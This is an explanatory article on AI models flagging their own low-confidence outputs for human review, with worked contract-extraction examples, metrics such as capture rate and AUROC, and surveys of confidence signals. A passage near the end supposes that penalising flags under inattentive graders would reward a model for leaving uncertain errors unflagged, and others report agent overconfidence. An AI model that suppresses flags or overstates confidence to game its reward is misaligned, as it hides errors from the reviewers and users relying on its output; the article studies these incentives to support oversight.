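# When a model flags its own uncertain outputs for human checking: errors removed, review load, and errors left behind

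## How self-flagging works and how to measure it

Self-flagging divides routine work between an AI model and people. The model processes a large batch of similar items, such as invoices or insurance claims, and estimates how likely each result is to be right. People check the results with low estimates, and the rest go out unchecked. This suits work where the model makes too many mistakes to go unsupervised, but checking every result would use up much of the time the model saves.

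Mistakes that carry a high confidence estimate are dangerous because nobody checks them before someone relies on them. Kumar (2026) argues in *Beyond Logprobs* that in tasks such as financial reconciliation, a silently wrong value is more dangerous than a visibly missing one. Anyone running such a system therefore has to count the errors it leaves behind as well as the checking it saves.

### From output to release

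Suppose a company uses a model to fill in ten fields for each of 1,000 supplier contracts, including the end date, the notice period and the governing law. Each filled field is one output, so the batch has 10,000 outputs. Each output comes with a *confidence*, a number or word that expresses how likely the output is to be right. The model may state the confidence itself, or a program may compute it from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote.

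The company picks a *threshold*, say 85 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a short program *flags* every output whose confidence falls below it. A notice period of 90 days with confidence 78 is flagged, while a governing-law field with confidence 97 is not. A reviewer opens each flagged field beside the contract, finds the clause, and confirms or corrects the value. The company then loads all the values, flagged or not, into one database. Unless it stores the flags too, later users cannot tell which values a person has checked.

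Working systems vary this pattern. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a system now in government use in Bangladesh. The model reads a scanned page of a handwritten land register and drafts the record. If its confidence in every field is at least 0.99 and no validation rule raises a warning, the page goes to a quick check, in which a reviewer compares the values with the scan and confirms them with one key. Every other page gets a field-by-field review. A person therefore sees every page, and the flag determines how closely they check it. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance prototype that filters out extractions below a default threshold of 0.7 and also puts quality flags on whole claims. We can't tell which system is stricter from the thresholds alone, because that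 depends on how each one computes confidence.

### Flagging and declining

When a model flags an output, the reviewer has a draft to start from, whereas when a model declines to answer, a person has to do the item from scratch. Starting from a draft can save a lot of time even where the model was unsure. In a small timing study by Munim and colleagues, operators handled register index pages sent to full review 2.9 times faster than they could type them from scratch. But a draft, unlike a blank, can mislead the person who checks it.

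Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, train models to decide, before writing an answer, whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. Delegating at this point saves the computation of an attempt but leaves no answer to review. A model can also withhold only its confidence estimate. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, note that a model may still give its prediction while raising a red flag about its confidence in that prediction.

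Most of the theory comes from work on machines that can decline to give an answer. In 1957 C. K. Chow designed an optimal reader for printed characters (reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). It rejected ambiguous signals because Chow thought undetected errors were the most serious concern. Chow's 1970 paper worked out how errors fall as rejects rise, with rejected patterns rescanned or inspected by hand, and how the best balance depends on the penalties assigned to errors and rejects. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called the approach selective classification and studied the trade-off in general terms. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep networks with an algorithm that finds a threshold for a trained network to meet a target error rate.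 Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best rule has the same form whether one sets a penalty for rejecting, caps the error rate or fixes the share of outputs to accept. In each case, apart from ties, the rule accepts an output if its expected error is below a threshold. Language models add another source of confidence scores, because a user can ask the model for one. In one of the baselines that Kumar tested, the model rates its own extraction from 0 to 100.

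### What to count

What counts as one output has to be settled before counting errors, because it changes the share sent to review. On the land registers, the threshold of 0.99 passed 76.2% of the record numbers taken alone, 66.0% of the lists of plot numbers, and 52.8% of whole pages, because a page passes only when all its fields do. The same model on the same pages therefore sends 24%, 34% or 47% of its outputs to full review.

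The standard of correctness matters just as much. In a second task on the same kind of record, Munim and colleagues found that the model's text for owners' names and addresses differed from the reference in about 4% of characters. That makes it a useful draft, but only 31.3% of the texts matched exactly. A field that the model leaves out has no confidence score, so Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, scores omissions separately from wrong values.

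For the contracts, each filled field is one output, and it is wrong if a careful reader of the contract would have entered a different value. The numbers below are invented and easy to check by hand, and later sections reuse them. The 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, fall into four bands by confidence.

| Band | Confidence | Outputs | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 and over | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0% |
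| B | 85 to 94 | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% |
| C | 70 to 84 | 1,200 | 130 | 10.8% |
| D | under 70 | 800 | 220 | 27.5% |

With a threshold of 85, the flags fall on bands C and D. Every output then belongs in one of four cells.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 1,650 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 150 | 7,850 | 8,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of numbers in this table.

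| Measure | Definition | At threshold 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | wrong outputs ÷ all outputs, before any review | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5% |
| Review load | flagged outputs ÷ all outputs | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20% |
| Capture rate | flagged wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs | 350 ÷ 500 = 70% |
| Flag precision | flagged wrong outputs ÷ flagged outputs | 350 ÷ 2,000 = 17.5% |
| Unflagged error rate | unflagged wrong outputs ÷ unflagged outputs | 150 ÷ 8,000 = 1.875% |
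| Final error rate | outputs still wrong after review ÷ all outputs | 150 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5%, if reviewers fix every error they see |

Capture rate and flag precision are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, the number of flagged errors. The 350 flagged errors are most of the errors in the batch but a small share of the flagged fields, more than four-fifths of which are correct. Chow had already noted that rejection catches results that would have been correct as well as errors.

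The unflagged error rate and the final error rate are also easy to confuse. An unflagged value taken from the database has a 1.875% chance of being wrong, while the company responsible for the whole batch has errors in 1.5% of it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the first quantity selective risk and the second, with perfect review, generalized risk. The share of outputs left unflagged, here 80%, is called *coverage* in the literature. The term "error rate" needs some care in older papers, since Chow's is a share of all inputs and so corresponds to generalized risk.

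The *error tolerance* is the highest unflagged error rate that the user of the work will accept. The threshold of 85 would meet a tolerance of 2% but not 1%.

The land registers provide a real example of such a table. Before any review, 13.2% of the index pages had at least one wrong field. The confidence rule sent 47.2% of the pages to full review and passed 2,702, of which 19 were wrong, an unflagged error rate of 0.7%. The pages sent to full review included 97.2% of all wrong pages. These figures imply that roughly 27% of the pages in full review were wrong.

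Such a table requires the right answer for every output, including the ones that nobody would normally check. Munim and colleagues took theirs from earlier typed transcriptions whose error rate they had not measured, so some of the pages counted as wrong may be right. In daily operation the bottom row is unknown, and the only way to estimate it is an *audit*, in which people check a random sample of unflagged outputs.

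### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold flags more outputs. The next table gives three settings for the contracts, again with reviewers who correct every error they see.

| Threshold | Bands flagged | Review load | Capture rate | Flag precision | Unflagged error rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | D | 8% | 44% | 27.5% | 3.04% | 2.8% |
| 85 | C and D | 20% | 70% | 17.5% | 1.875% | 1.5% |
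| 95 | B, C and D | 40% | 88% | 11% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Reviewers find fewer errors per check in each successive band. They find an error in about one in four outputs in band D, one in nine in band C and one in 22 in band B, and would find one in 100 in band A. Chow proved that with the best possible trade-off, the first rejections always remove the most errors, and further reductions require more rejections as the error rate falls.

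Real reviewers miss things. *Reviewer success* is the chance that a person who checks a wrong output finds the error and corrects it. Flags bring a share of the errors before a reviewer (the capture rate), and the reviewer removes a share of those, so

**final error rate = base error rate × (1 − capture rate × reviewer success).**

At threshold 85 with perfect review, this gives 5% × (1 − 0.70) = 1.5%. If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors they look at, the result is 5% × (1 − 0.70 × 0.80) = 2.2%, made up of 150 unflagged errors and 70 flagged errors that reviewers missed. At threshold 95, with reviewers who catch 60% of the errors they look at, 2.36% remain. The company using that threshold ends up with more errors than the one with the lower threshold and more careful reviewers, even though it checks twice as many fields.

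The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 1,650 correct fields flagged for review at threshold 85, they would add 16 or 17 errors. Under the formula, unflagged errors also set a minimum final error rate, which reviewers cannot lower however careful they are.

### Ranking and the risk-coverage curve

How well a threshold works depends on how well confidence ranks right outputs above wrong ones. This is called *discrimination*, and its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is about 0.82 for the contracts, if a right and a wrong output in the same band count as half a success. It was 0.946 for whole index pages of the land registers, which helps explain how one threshold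 could catch 97% of the wrong pages there.

*Calibration* is a separate property. It is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers. In Fisch and colleagues' lung-cancer example, 70% of the patients a model gives a risk of 0.7 should develop cancer. The contract model is poorly calibrated, since outputs in band C have a confidence of 70 to 84 but 89% of them are right. This does little harm to flagging, because anyone could rescale the scores without changing their order, move the threshold to match, and flag exactly the same fields. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise require only that confidence rank the outputs coherently. Calibration matters when someone wants to calculate the expected number of errors directly from the scores.

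The *risk-coverage curve* plots the unflagged error rate (vertical axis) against the share of outputs left unflagged (horizontal axis) across all thresholds. For the contracts, the error rate is 5% at the far right, where nothing is flagged. Further left, the rate falls to 3.04% with 92% of outputs unflagged, 1.875% with 80% and 1.0% with 60%. The drop is steep at first and then flattens.

The shape of the curve further left depends on differences within band A, which the table does not record. If fields in that band with a confidence of 99 are wrong as often as those with 95, the curve stays flat at 1%. Checking more fields would still reduce the number of errors in the batch, but the remaining unchecked fields would be no more reliable. If confidence did not separate correct fields from incorrect ones at all, the whole curve would be flat at 5%. Flagging a fifth of the outputs would then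 catch a fifth of the errors, no better than picking fields at random.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured such curves on standard image collections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to answer every time. Its error rate was 3.8% on the 93% of images it was most confident about, 1.5% on the top 85% and 0.9% on the top 79%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they compared two ways of computing confidence, which ranked the same network's answers in different orders. With 60% of images accepted, the error rate was 10% using one method and more than 20% using the other.

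Researchers often compare methods by reducing the curve to a single number, the area under it. Traub and colleagues object that this area gives too much weight to errors made at the highest confidence, and that it can get worse when the ranking or the classifier improves. They propose the area under the curve of generalized risk instead, which can be read as the average risk of an undetected failure. They tested 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, and the new measure changed the ranking of methods on five of them. Both areas average over thresholds that a given company would never use, so for a single job such as the contracts, it is more useful to compare the curves at the review load the company can handle.

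## Getting a confidence signal and testing it

The shape of the risk-coverage curve depends on where the confidence scores come from. Anyone who can prompt a model can ask it for a confidence score, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them or the company runs the model itself. A separate predictor can combine all of these signals, but someone has to train it on outputs for which the right answers are known.

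### A stated number or a yes/no flag

A model can report its confidence by writing a number from 0 to 100, or a word such as "high", beside each answer. This signal takes the least computation, since it adds only a few tokens (words or pieces of words). Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it is the only signal available for many widely used models.

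When models state their confidence as a number, the number is usually high. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Agents, which work through longer tasks in many steps, can be further off. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents predicted a 77% success rate after finishing their tasks, but the true rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs in the finished work tended to give the best calibrated estimates, but these were still too high.

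Letting the model reason before it states its confidence can help. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on one model, DeepSeek R1-32B, with 270 questions. When the model gave its answer and confidence at once, AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning first, AUROC rose to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. In content moderation, however, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, found that reasoning raised the models' confidence without improving calibration, and they left reasoning out of their reported results.

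Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence tracks the correctness of its answer or its later decision to give that answer to a user. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would follow. Later it was shown its answer and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Four models without reasoning answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, and four reasoning models answered four sets, one of them free-form. Kumaran then measured how well the earlier confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers given to the user from those withheld. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the second comparison than for the first. For token probabilities in the models without reasoning, the average gap was only 0.015.

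Such a gap could arise even if confidence reflected only evidence about correctness. If a model withheld every answer whose confidence fell below some cutoff, confidence would predict withholding perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, what remained of the worded ratings still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). This argument assumes that token probabilities are a good proxy for the evidence behind an answer, and they are a worse proxy in reasoning models. Still, the result is a reason to treat a stated confidence of 95 partly as a sign that the model would stand by its answer.

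A yes/no flag ("should a person check this?") is much like the choice to commit to an answer or withhold it. One drawback is that the model sets the review load. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Kumaran's four models without reasoning got 29% to 49% of the questions right, but withheld 6% to 83% of their answers, depending on the model. They withheld less often when Kumaran removed a cautionary clause from the prompt. The choices did carry some information, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

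How useful a model's confidence is also depends on the kind of work. A small test of two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, covered 2,004 decisions on school mathematics, general knowledge, common misconceptions and SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to fix. Confidence was a meaningful signal on structured question answering but of little value on the software tasks. Because the test was so small, that contrast is more dependable than any exact figure from it. Filling in contract fields looks closer to question answering than to software engineering, but a company would have to confirm this on its own contracts.

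### Agreement among repeated samples

A program can also put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and see how often the answers match. Suppose ten readings of a contract's notice period give 90 days seven times, 60 days twice and 30 days once. The simplest score is the share of the most common answer, 0.7. Another is *semantic entropy*, which groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread:

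**H = −Σ q log₂ q,**

where q is the share of answers in each group. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, H is 1.16 bits. Ten matching answers give 0, and ten different ones give 3.32.

Podolak and Verma compared this signal with stated confidence while keeping the number of tokens roughly equal.

| Signal | Tokens per question | Answers right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
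| Stated number after forced reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| Entropy of ten answers, no reasoning | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |

Sampling was best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but reasoning produced more right answers, and a company needs both accurate answers and a good ranking. On questions that only required recalling a fact, the gap in AUROC nearly closed (0.84 for the stated number after reasoning, 0.89 for entropy).

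The amount of computation grows with the number of samples. Reading 10,000 contract fields ten times each produces 100,000 answers, which then have to be grouped. Podolak and Verma used another language model to do this. Measuring agreement also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If an amendment on a contract's last page changes the notice period, but all ten samples take it from the original clause, H is 0 and the wrong value isn't flagged.

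### Token probabilities

As a model writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program can combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer into a score with almost no extra computation, but the score's usefulness depends on how it combines them. Suppose a party's name runs to 20 tokens, 19 of them with a probability of 0.99 and one, in the middle of an unusual surname, with 0.40. The product of all 20 is 0.33, the lowest is 0.40, and the geometric mean is 0.95. The doubtful token barely lowers the geometric mean. It lowers the product much more, but the product also falls as answers get longer, so it would flag long names more often than short ones even if the model were equally accurate on both.

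In Kumaran's models without reasoning, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for the confidence numbers the models stated. These were multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, so there was no need to combine probabilities from several tokens. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared signals on free-form factual questions at equal review loads, using three models and three question sets. On average, 59% of the answers flagged by mean token probability were wrong, against 85% of those flagged by semantic entropy.

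A better way of combining token probabilities may close some of that gap. Yang and colleagues tested yes/no predictions of whether a small model could solve a mathematics problem. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives yes and no equal weight. Predictions based on the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, close to the 0.78 for predictions based on agreement among five answers.

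Token probabilities are a weaker confidence signal in reasoning models. Such a model may have been uncertain much earlier in its reasoning, when it chose between two clauses, and its final tokens may only copy out that choice. Kumaran could compute both token probabilities and stated confidence for seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and stated confidence ranked the answers better in four of them.

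### A separate predictor

Bachar and colleagues combined several confidence signals for content moderation, where a model decides whether a post or video breaks a given rule. They prompted the model to answer with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive and 3 if the rule was unclear. They then recorded the probability of the most likely token, its lead over the second most likely, the entropy of the top five, the model's stated confidence and whether it had answered 2 or 3. They trained a ridge regression (a linear formula that keeps its weights small) to estimate from these signals the chance that the model was right, using about 3,500 labelled examples for texts and 800 for videos.

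The next table compares the predictor with single measures based on token probabilities. For the single measures, it shows the highest AUROC any of them reached and the share sent to people under the one with the lowest total cost.

| Material and model | AUROC, single measure | AUROC, predictor | Sent to people, single measure | Sent to people, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.93 | 37% | 16% |
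| Texts, GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.91 | 31% | 17% |
| Texts, Qwen3-14B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 9% | 23% |
| Videos, GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | 36% | 27% |
| Videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 0.68 | 30% | 7% |

The gain for GPT-4o mini on texts is large, but the other rows show why a smaller review load does not prove that a signal is better. Each method had its own threshold, tuned to minimise the combined cost of reviews and missed errors, so part of the change in load comes from the difference in thresholds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on videos, the predictor ranked outputs worse than a single token measure did, yet the estimated cost fell from $51 to $40. Sending nothing to people would have cost $42. Most of the saving came from checking fewer outputs, with Bachar and colleagues pricing a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error. This is another reason to compare signals at the same review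 load.

Leaving stated confidence out of the combined signal raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, though on texts the token measures mattered more for most models.

A predictor with access to a model's internals can use much more than the model's output. Zhang and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a similar approach, which adds a confidence score "head" to the model itself. A probe needs labelled answers and one round of fitting, after which it adds very little computation per answer. For contracts, the labels should come from a random sample of all the fields. Corrections from ordinary review cover only flagged fields, so a predictor trained on them alone would have no examples of high-confidence errors.

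### What calibration can and cannot change

Recalibrating the scores makes them match actual accuracy more closely but doesn't reduce the number of outputs people need to check, as the contract example suggested and a short proof shows. To recalibrate, take some outputs with known answers, fit a curve from stated confidence to the share that were right, and replace each score with the value on the curve.

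Rescaling confidence with a strictly increasing function g doesn't change which sets of outputs a threshold can flag. If c is an output's confidence and t is the threshold, then c < t exactly when g(c) < g(t), so a threshold of t on the old scale flags the same outputs as g(t) on the new one. Conversely, for any threshold on the new scale, some threshold on the old scale flags the same outputs, because g preserves order and ties. Every available review load therefore keeps its flagged outputs, capture rate and unflagged error rate, and the risk-coverage curve and AUROC stay the same.

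Shen, who proves this result, also gives an example. The smallest Gemma 3 model stated very high confidence on school science questions but got only about a quarter of them right. A fitted curve cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.687 to 0.030, but AUROC stayed at 0.516, so the scores were still useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A larger Gemma 3 model had the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.509, even though it got 89% of the same questions right.

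Recalibration can appear to save work if nobody adjusts the threshold to match. In the contract example, 89% of band C is right, so recalibration might turn a score of 70 into 85 and a score of 85 into 93. If the company leaves its threshold at 85, the program flags only band D. Reviewers get 800 fields instead of 2,000, and the error rate among unflagged fields rises from 1.875% to 3.04%. Lowering the threshold to 70 on the original scores would have had the same effect.

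Calibrated scores are still worth having because they allow two calculations that scores that only rank fields do not. The company can forecast how many errors it will release by adding up the chance of error over all unflagged fields. It can also compare the cost of checking a field with the expected cost of leaving it unchecked. If a check costs $1 and a wrong notice period costs $50, a field is worth checking when its chance of error exceeds 2%, assuming the check would catch the error.

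The proof covers a single function applied to every output. Recalibrating each type of field separately can improve the selection of outputs to flag. Suppose governing-law fields with a score of 80 are right 98% of the time, and notice periods with the same score are right only 75% of the time. One curve for all fields would still give both the same score, but separate curves would get the notice periods reviewed first.

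### Computing AUROC, and where it misleads

AUROC compares the confidence of every right output with that of every wrong one. A pair counts as 1 if the right output has higher confidence, 0.5 if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. Say a reviewer has checked six contract fields. Four are right, with confidence 97, 95, 90 and 78, and two are wrong, with 90 and 70, which makes eight pairs. The wrong field at 70 is below all four right fields, which adds 4. The wrong field at 90 is below two of them, tied with one and above one, which adds 2.5. AUROC is 6.5 ÷ 8, or 0.81.

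Because this average covers the whole ranking, it reveals little about any particular part of it. Suppose two signals each sort twelve fields, two of them wrong, from most to least suspicious. Signal P puts the wrong fields first and eighth, and signal Q puts them fourth and fifth. Both have an AUROC of 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70, but a reviewer who checks only the top three fields finds one error with P and none with Q, while a reviewer who checks the top five finds one with P and both with Q.

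| Fields checked | Errors found with signal P | Errors found with signal Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |

A team with time for two checks should choose P, and a team with time for five should choose Q.

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this in a related task. The system looks for factual errors in peer reviews of research papers, so it judges comments written by people or other AI systems, not its own output. A language model breaks each comment into separate premises, and a cheaper model estimates the probability that each premise is true. The lowest probability becomes the comment's score. Of 6,466 comments on language-processing papers, 308 (4.8%) contained an error. AUROC was 0.66 for PremiseCheck and 0.63 for GPT-5.5, which judged each comment as a whole. But among the 5% most suspicious comments, about 10% to 14% of those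 PremiseCheck flagged contained errors, two to three times the rate for random picks. GPT-5.5 did little better than random there.

An AUROC from a small test can also be far from the true value, and the number of errors in the test matters more than the number of outputs. Song and colleagues had 2,585 comments from natural-science reviews, but only 65 were wrong. The two systems' measured AUROCs differed by 0.3 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from 8.9 points in favour of GPT-5.5 to 7.6 in favour of PremiseCheck. A random sample of 1,000 contract fields would contain about 50 errors, which is enough to distinguish a good signal from a useless one but not to rank two decent ones. The test also has to use the same prompt and scale as the live system. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, notes that comparisons between confidence signals can change with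 the measurement method, even when the answers and correctness labels stay the same.

### Signals with few distinct values

A threshold can only separate outputs that have different scores. If the contract model reported only the four bands, the company could choose a review load of 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% or 100%. A team with time to check 30% of the fields would have to check only the 20% in bands C and D, or add a random half of band B. That half would contain about 45 of the band's 90 errors, since all fields in the band have the same score and the team couldn't use it to pick those more likely to be wrong.

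A yes/no flag is the coarsest kind of score. If the model only flagged whether an output fell in bands C and D, AUROC would be 0.76, not far below the 0.82 for all four bands, but the only possible review loads would be 0%, 20% and 100%. *Beyond accuracy* therefore distinguishes how well a score ranks outputs from the range of thresholds it offers. Numbers from 0 to 100 can be just as coarse. On MMLU-Pro, one of Kumaran's models, Gemma 4 31B, gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, so few outputs could be separated by a threshold. Agreement among ten samples, scored by the share of the most common answer, can take at most ten values.

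Some recalibration methods make this worse. Isotonic regression, a popular method, fits a step function that never decreases, so all scores on the same step become equal. The proof above doesn't cover it because it isn't strictly increasing. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and to a single level in the worst cases, while a smooth, strictly increasing curve kept all the levels distinct.

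Token probabilities can turn a two-valued flag into a fine scale. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, trained small models to end each answer with a special marker, either confident or unconfident. A program then scores the answer by dividing the probability of the confident marker by the combined probability of both markers. Answers scoring 0.9 and 0.6 would both be marked confident, but a threshold between those scores would separate them. Chuang and colleagues could then set thresholds that sent 5%, 10%, 15% and so on of the questions to a stronger model. On four public question sets, their score gave better results than stated confidence or ordinary token probabilities.

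### How training shapes the signal

Most tests of language models count right answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy treats a declined question as a wrong one, so under that score a guess can only help. Some training methods try to repair this by giving declining a value of its own. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and declining earns r. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so declining pays when

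**p < (1 + r) ÷ 2.**

In theory, the reward r sets a threshold for the model's chance of being correct, below which it should decline. The threshold is 50% when r = 0, 75% when r = 0.5, and 25% when r = −0.5.

Changing r barely changed how often the models answered. Zhang and colleagues used a method called TruthRL to train three models with all three values of r, on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen3-8B answered 77% with r = 0.5 and 79% with r = −0.5. The training also didn't make the models much better at choosing what to decline. On average, the original model had got 84% of the declined questions wrong, about the same as semantic entropy achieved with no special training. A threshold outside the model looks safer for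 a company that needs to control its review load.

Training a model only for right answers can make its confidence signals less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, token probabilities, self-ratings and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. The net effect was still usually good, as the area under the risk-coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and signal because there were fewer errors to find. But a signal that worked on an earlier model needs to be tested again on the new one.

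Researchers can also train the confidence itself. A common approach is to subtract a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

**p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).**

The average penalty is smallest when c = p, so it encourages a model to report its true probability of being right. It gives a weaker incentive to tell good outputs from bad. A contract model that assigned 95% confidence to every field would be perfectly calibrated but useless for flagging, and its average penalty would be 0.0475. Assigning each field the true rate for its band would lower the penalty only to 0.042.

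Training a model to flag its uncertain outputs can make it worse at the task itself. Yang and colleagues found this when they trained models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose between solving a problem and delegating it. Models trained to copy the correct label kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. The labels also went out of date, because they described what each model could do before training. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which let them write out their reasoning and rewarded them for reaching the correct label, kept almost all of their performance and in most cases predicted success better.

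Managers who want fewer checks might penalise the model for flagging. Suppose training deducts 1 point for an unflagged error and f points for a flag. Flagging then improves the model's expected score only where the chance of error is greater than f. With f = 0.05, the contract model should flag bands C and D, as it does now. With f = 0.15, it should flag only band D, and with f = 0.30, nothing. The incentive to flag weakens further if the people grading the training examples overlook mistakes. If they notice only 40% of unflagged errors, leaving a band C field unflagged loses 0.108 × 0.4 = 0.043 points on average, less than a flag at f = 0.05. The model would then score best by not flagging band C, and 130 more errors would go out unchecked.

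In theory, this behavior is rewarded, but the TruthRL results suggest that real models may follow such incentives only loosely. There is still little reason to take the risk, because a company that wants fewer checks can lower the threshold without changing the scores.

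## Why the review load can stay high when errors fall

Suppose a new version of the contract model makes 250 mistakes in the batch of 10,000 fields, half as many as the old version. The amount of checking could fall by more than half or not at all, depending on which errors disappear and how the confidence scores change. This is because reviewers check the flagged fields, and at a threshold of 85, more than four-fifths of those were already correct.

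### How errors, flags and load fit together

There are two ways to count the wrong outputs that reviewers see. One is to multiply the number of wrong outputs by the capture rate, and the other is to multiply the number of flagged outputs by the flag precision. For the contracts, 500 × 0.70 and 2,000 × 0.175 both give 350. Dividing both counts by the size of the batch and rearranging gives

**review load = base error rate × capture rate ÷ flag precision.**

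With the old model and a threshold of 85, this is 0.05 × 0.70 ÷ 0.175 = 0.20.

The identity holds for any confidence signal because it only counts outputs, so it can't be used by itself to forecast the load. It does show that a company expecting load to fall in step with errors is assuming that capture rate and flag precision will stay the same, but precision often changes. If a model makes fewer mistakes but the program flags the same fields as before, fewer of those fields contain errors, and the fall in precision cancels the fall in the base error rate.

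Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove a companion identity for the errors that go out unchecked:

**unflagged error rate = base error rate × (1 − capture rate) ÷ (1 − review load).**

For the contracts, this is 0.05 × 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 1.875%. The two identities link five measures, so anyone who knows three can work out the other two. This is useful with published studies, which rarely report all five.

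### Three ways to halve the errors

Suppose the company's error tolerance is 2%. With the old model, the company has to flag bands C and D, because flagging band D alone leaves an unflagged error rate of 3.04%. The next table compares this case with three situations in which the new model makes 250 errors. Reviewers again correct every error they see.

| Situation | Review load | Capture rate | Flag precision | Reviews per error caught | Unflagged error rate | Final error rate |
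|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, threshold 85 | 20% | 70% | 17.5% | 5.7 | 1.875% | 1.5% |
| Errors halve in every band, threshold 85 | 20% | 70% | 8.75% | 11.4 | 0.94% | 0.75% |
| Errors halve in every band, threshold 70 | 8% | 44% | 13.75% | 7.3 | 1.52% | 1.4% |
| Errors halve in bands C and D only, threshold 85 | 20% | 40% | 5% | 20 | 1.875% | 1.5% |

If errors halve in every band and nobody changes the threshold, reviewers check the same 2,000 fields but find 175 errors instead of 350, and the company releases half as many errors. The company may want this. If it tightens its tolerance from 2% to 1% when it gets a better model, it has to keep the threshold at 85, and its load stays at 20%. If it still only needs 2%, it is reviewing more fields than it needs to. It could also mistake the drop in flag precision for a sign that the flags have got worse, although AUROC is still 0.82.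 Reviewers may also find the work harder because people tend to miss rare errors, which is why *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying very accurate output can cost more.

If the company lowers the threshold to 70, reviewers check only the 800 fields in band D. The review load falls from 20% to 8%, and the unflagged error rate is 1.52%, which is within the tolerance. The company can't stop flagging, because without review 2.5% of all fields would be wrong, which is above the tolerance. Almost all of the improvement now reduces labour, and the final error rate falls only from 1.5% to 1.4%.

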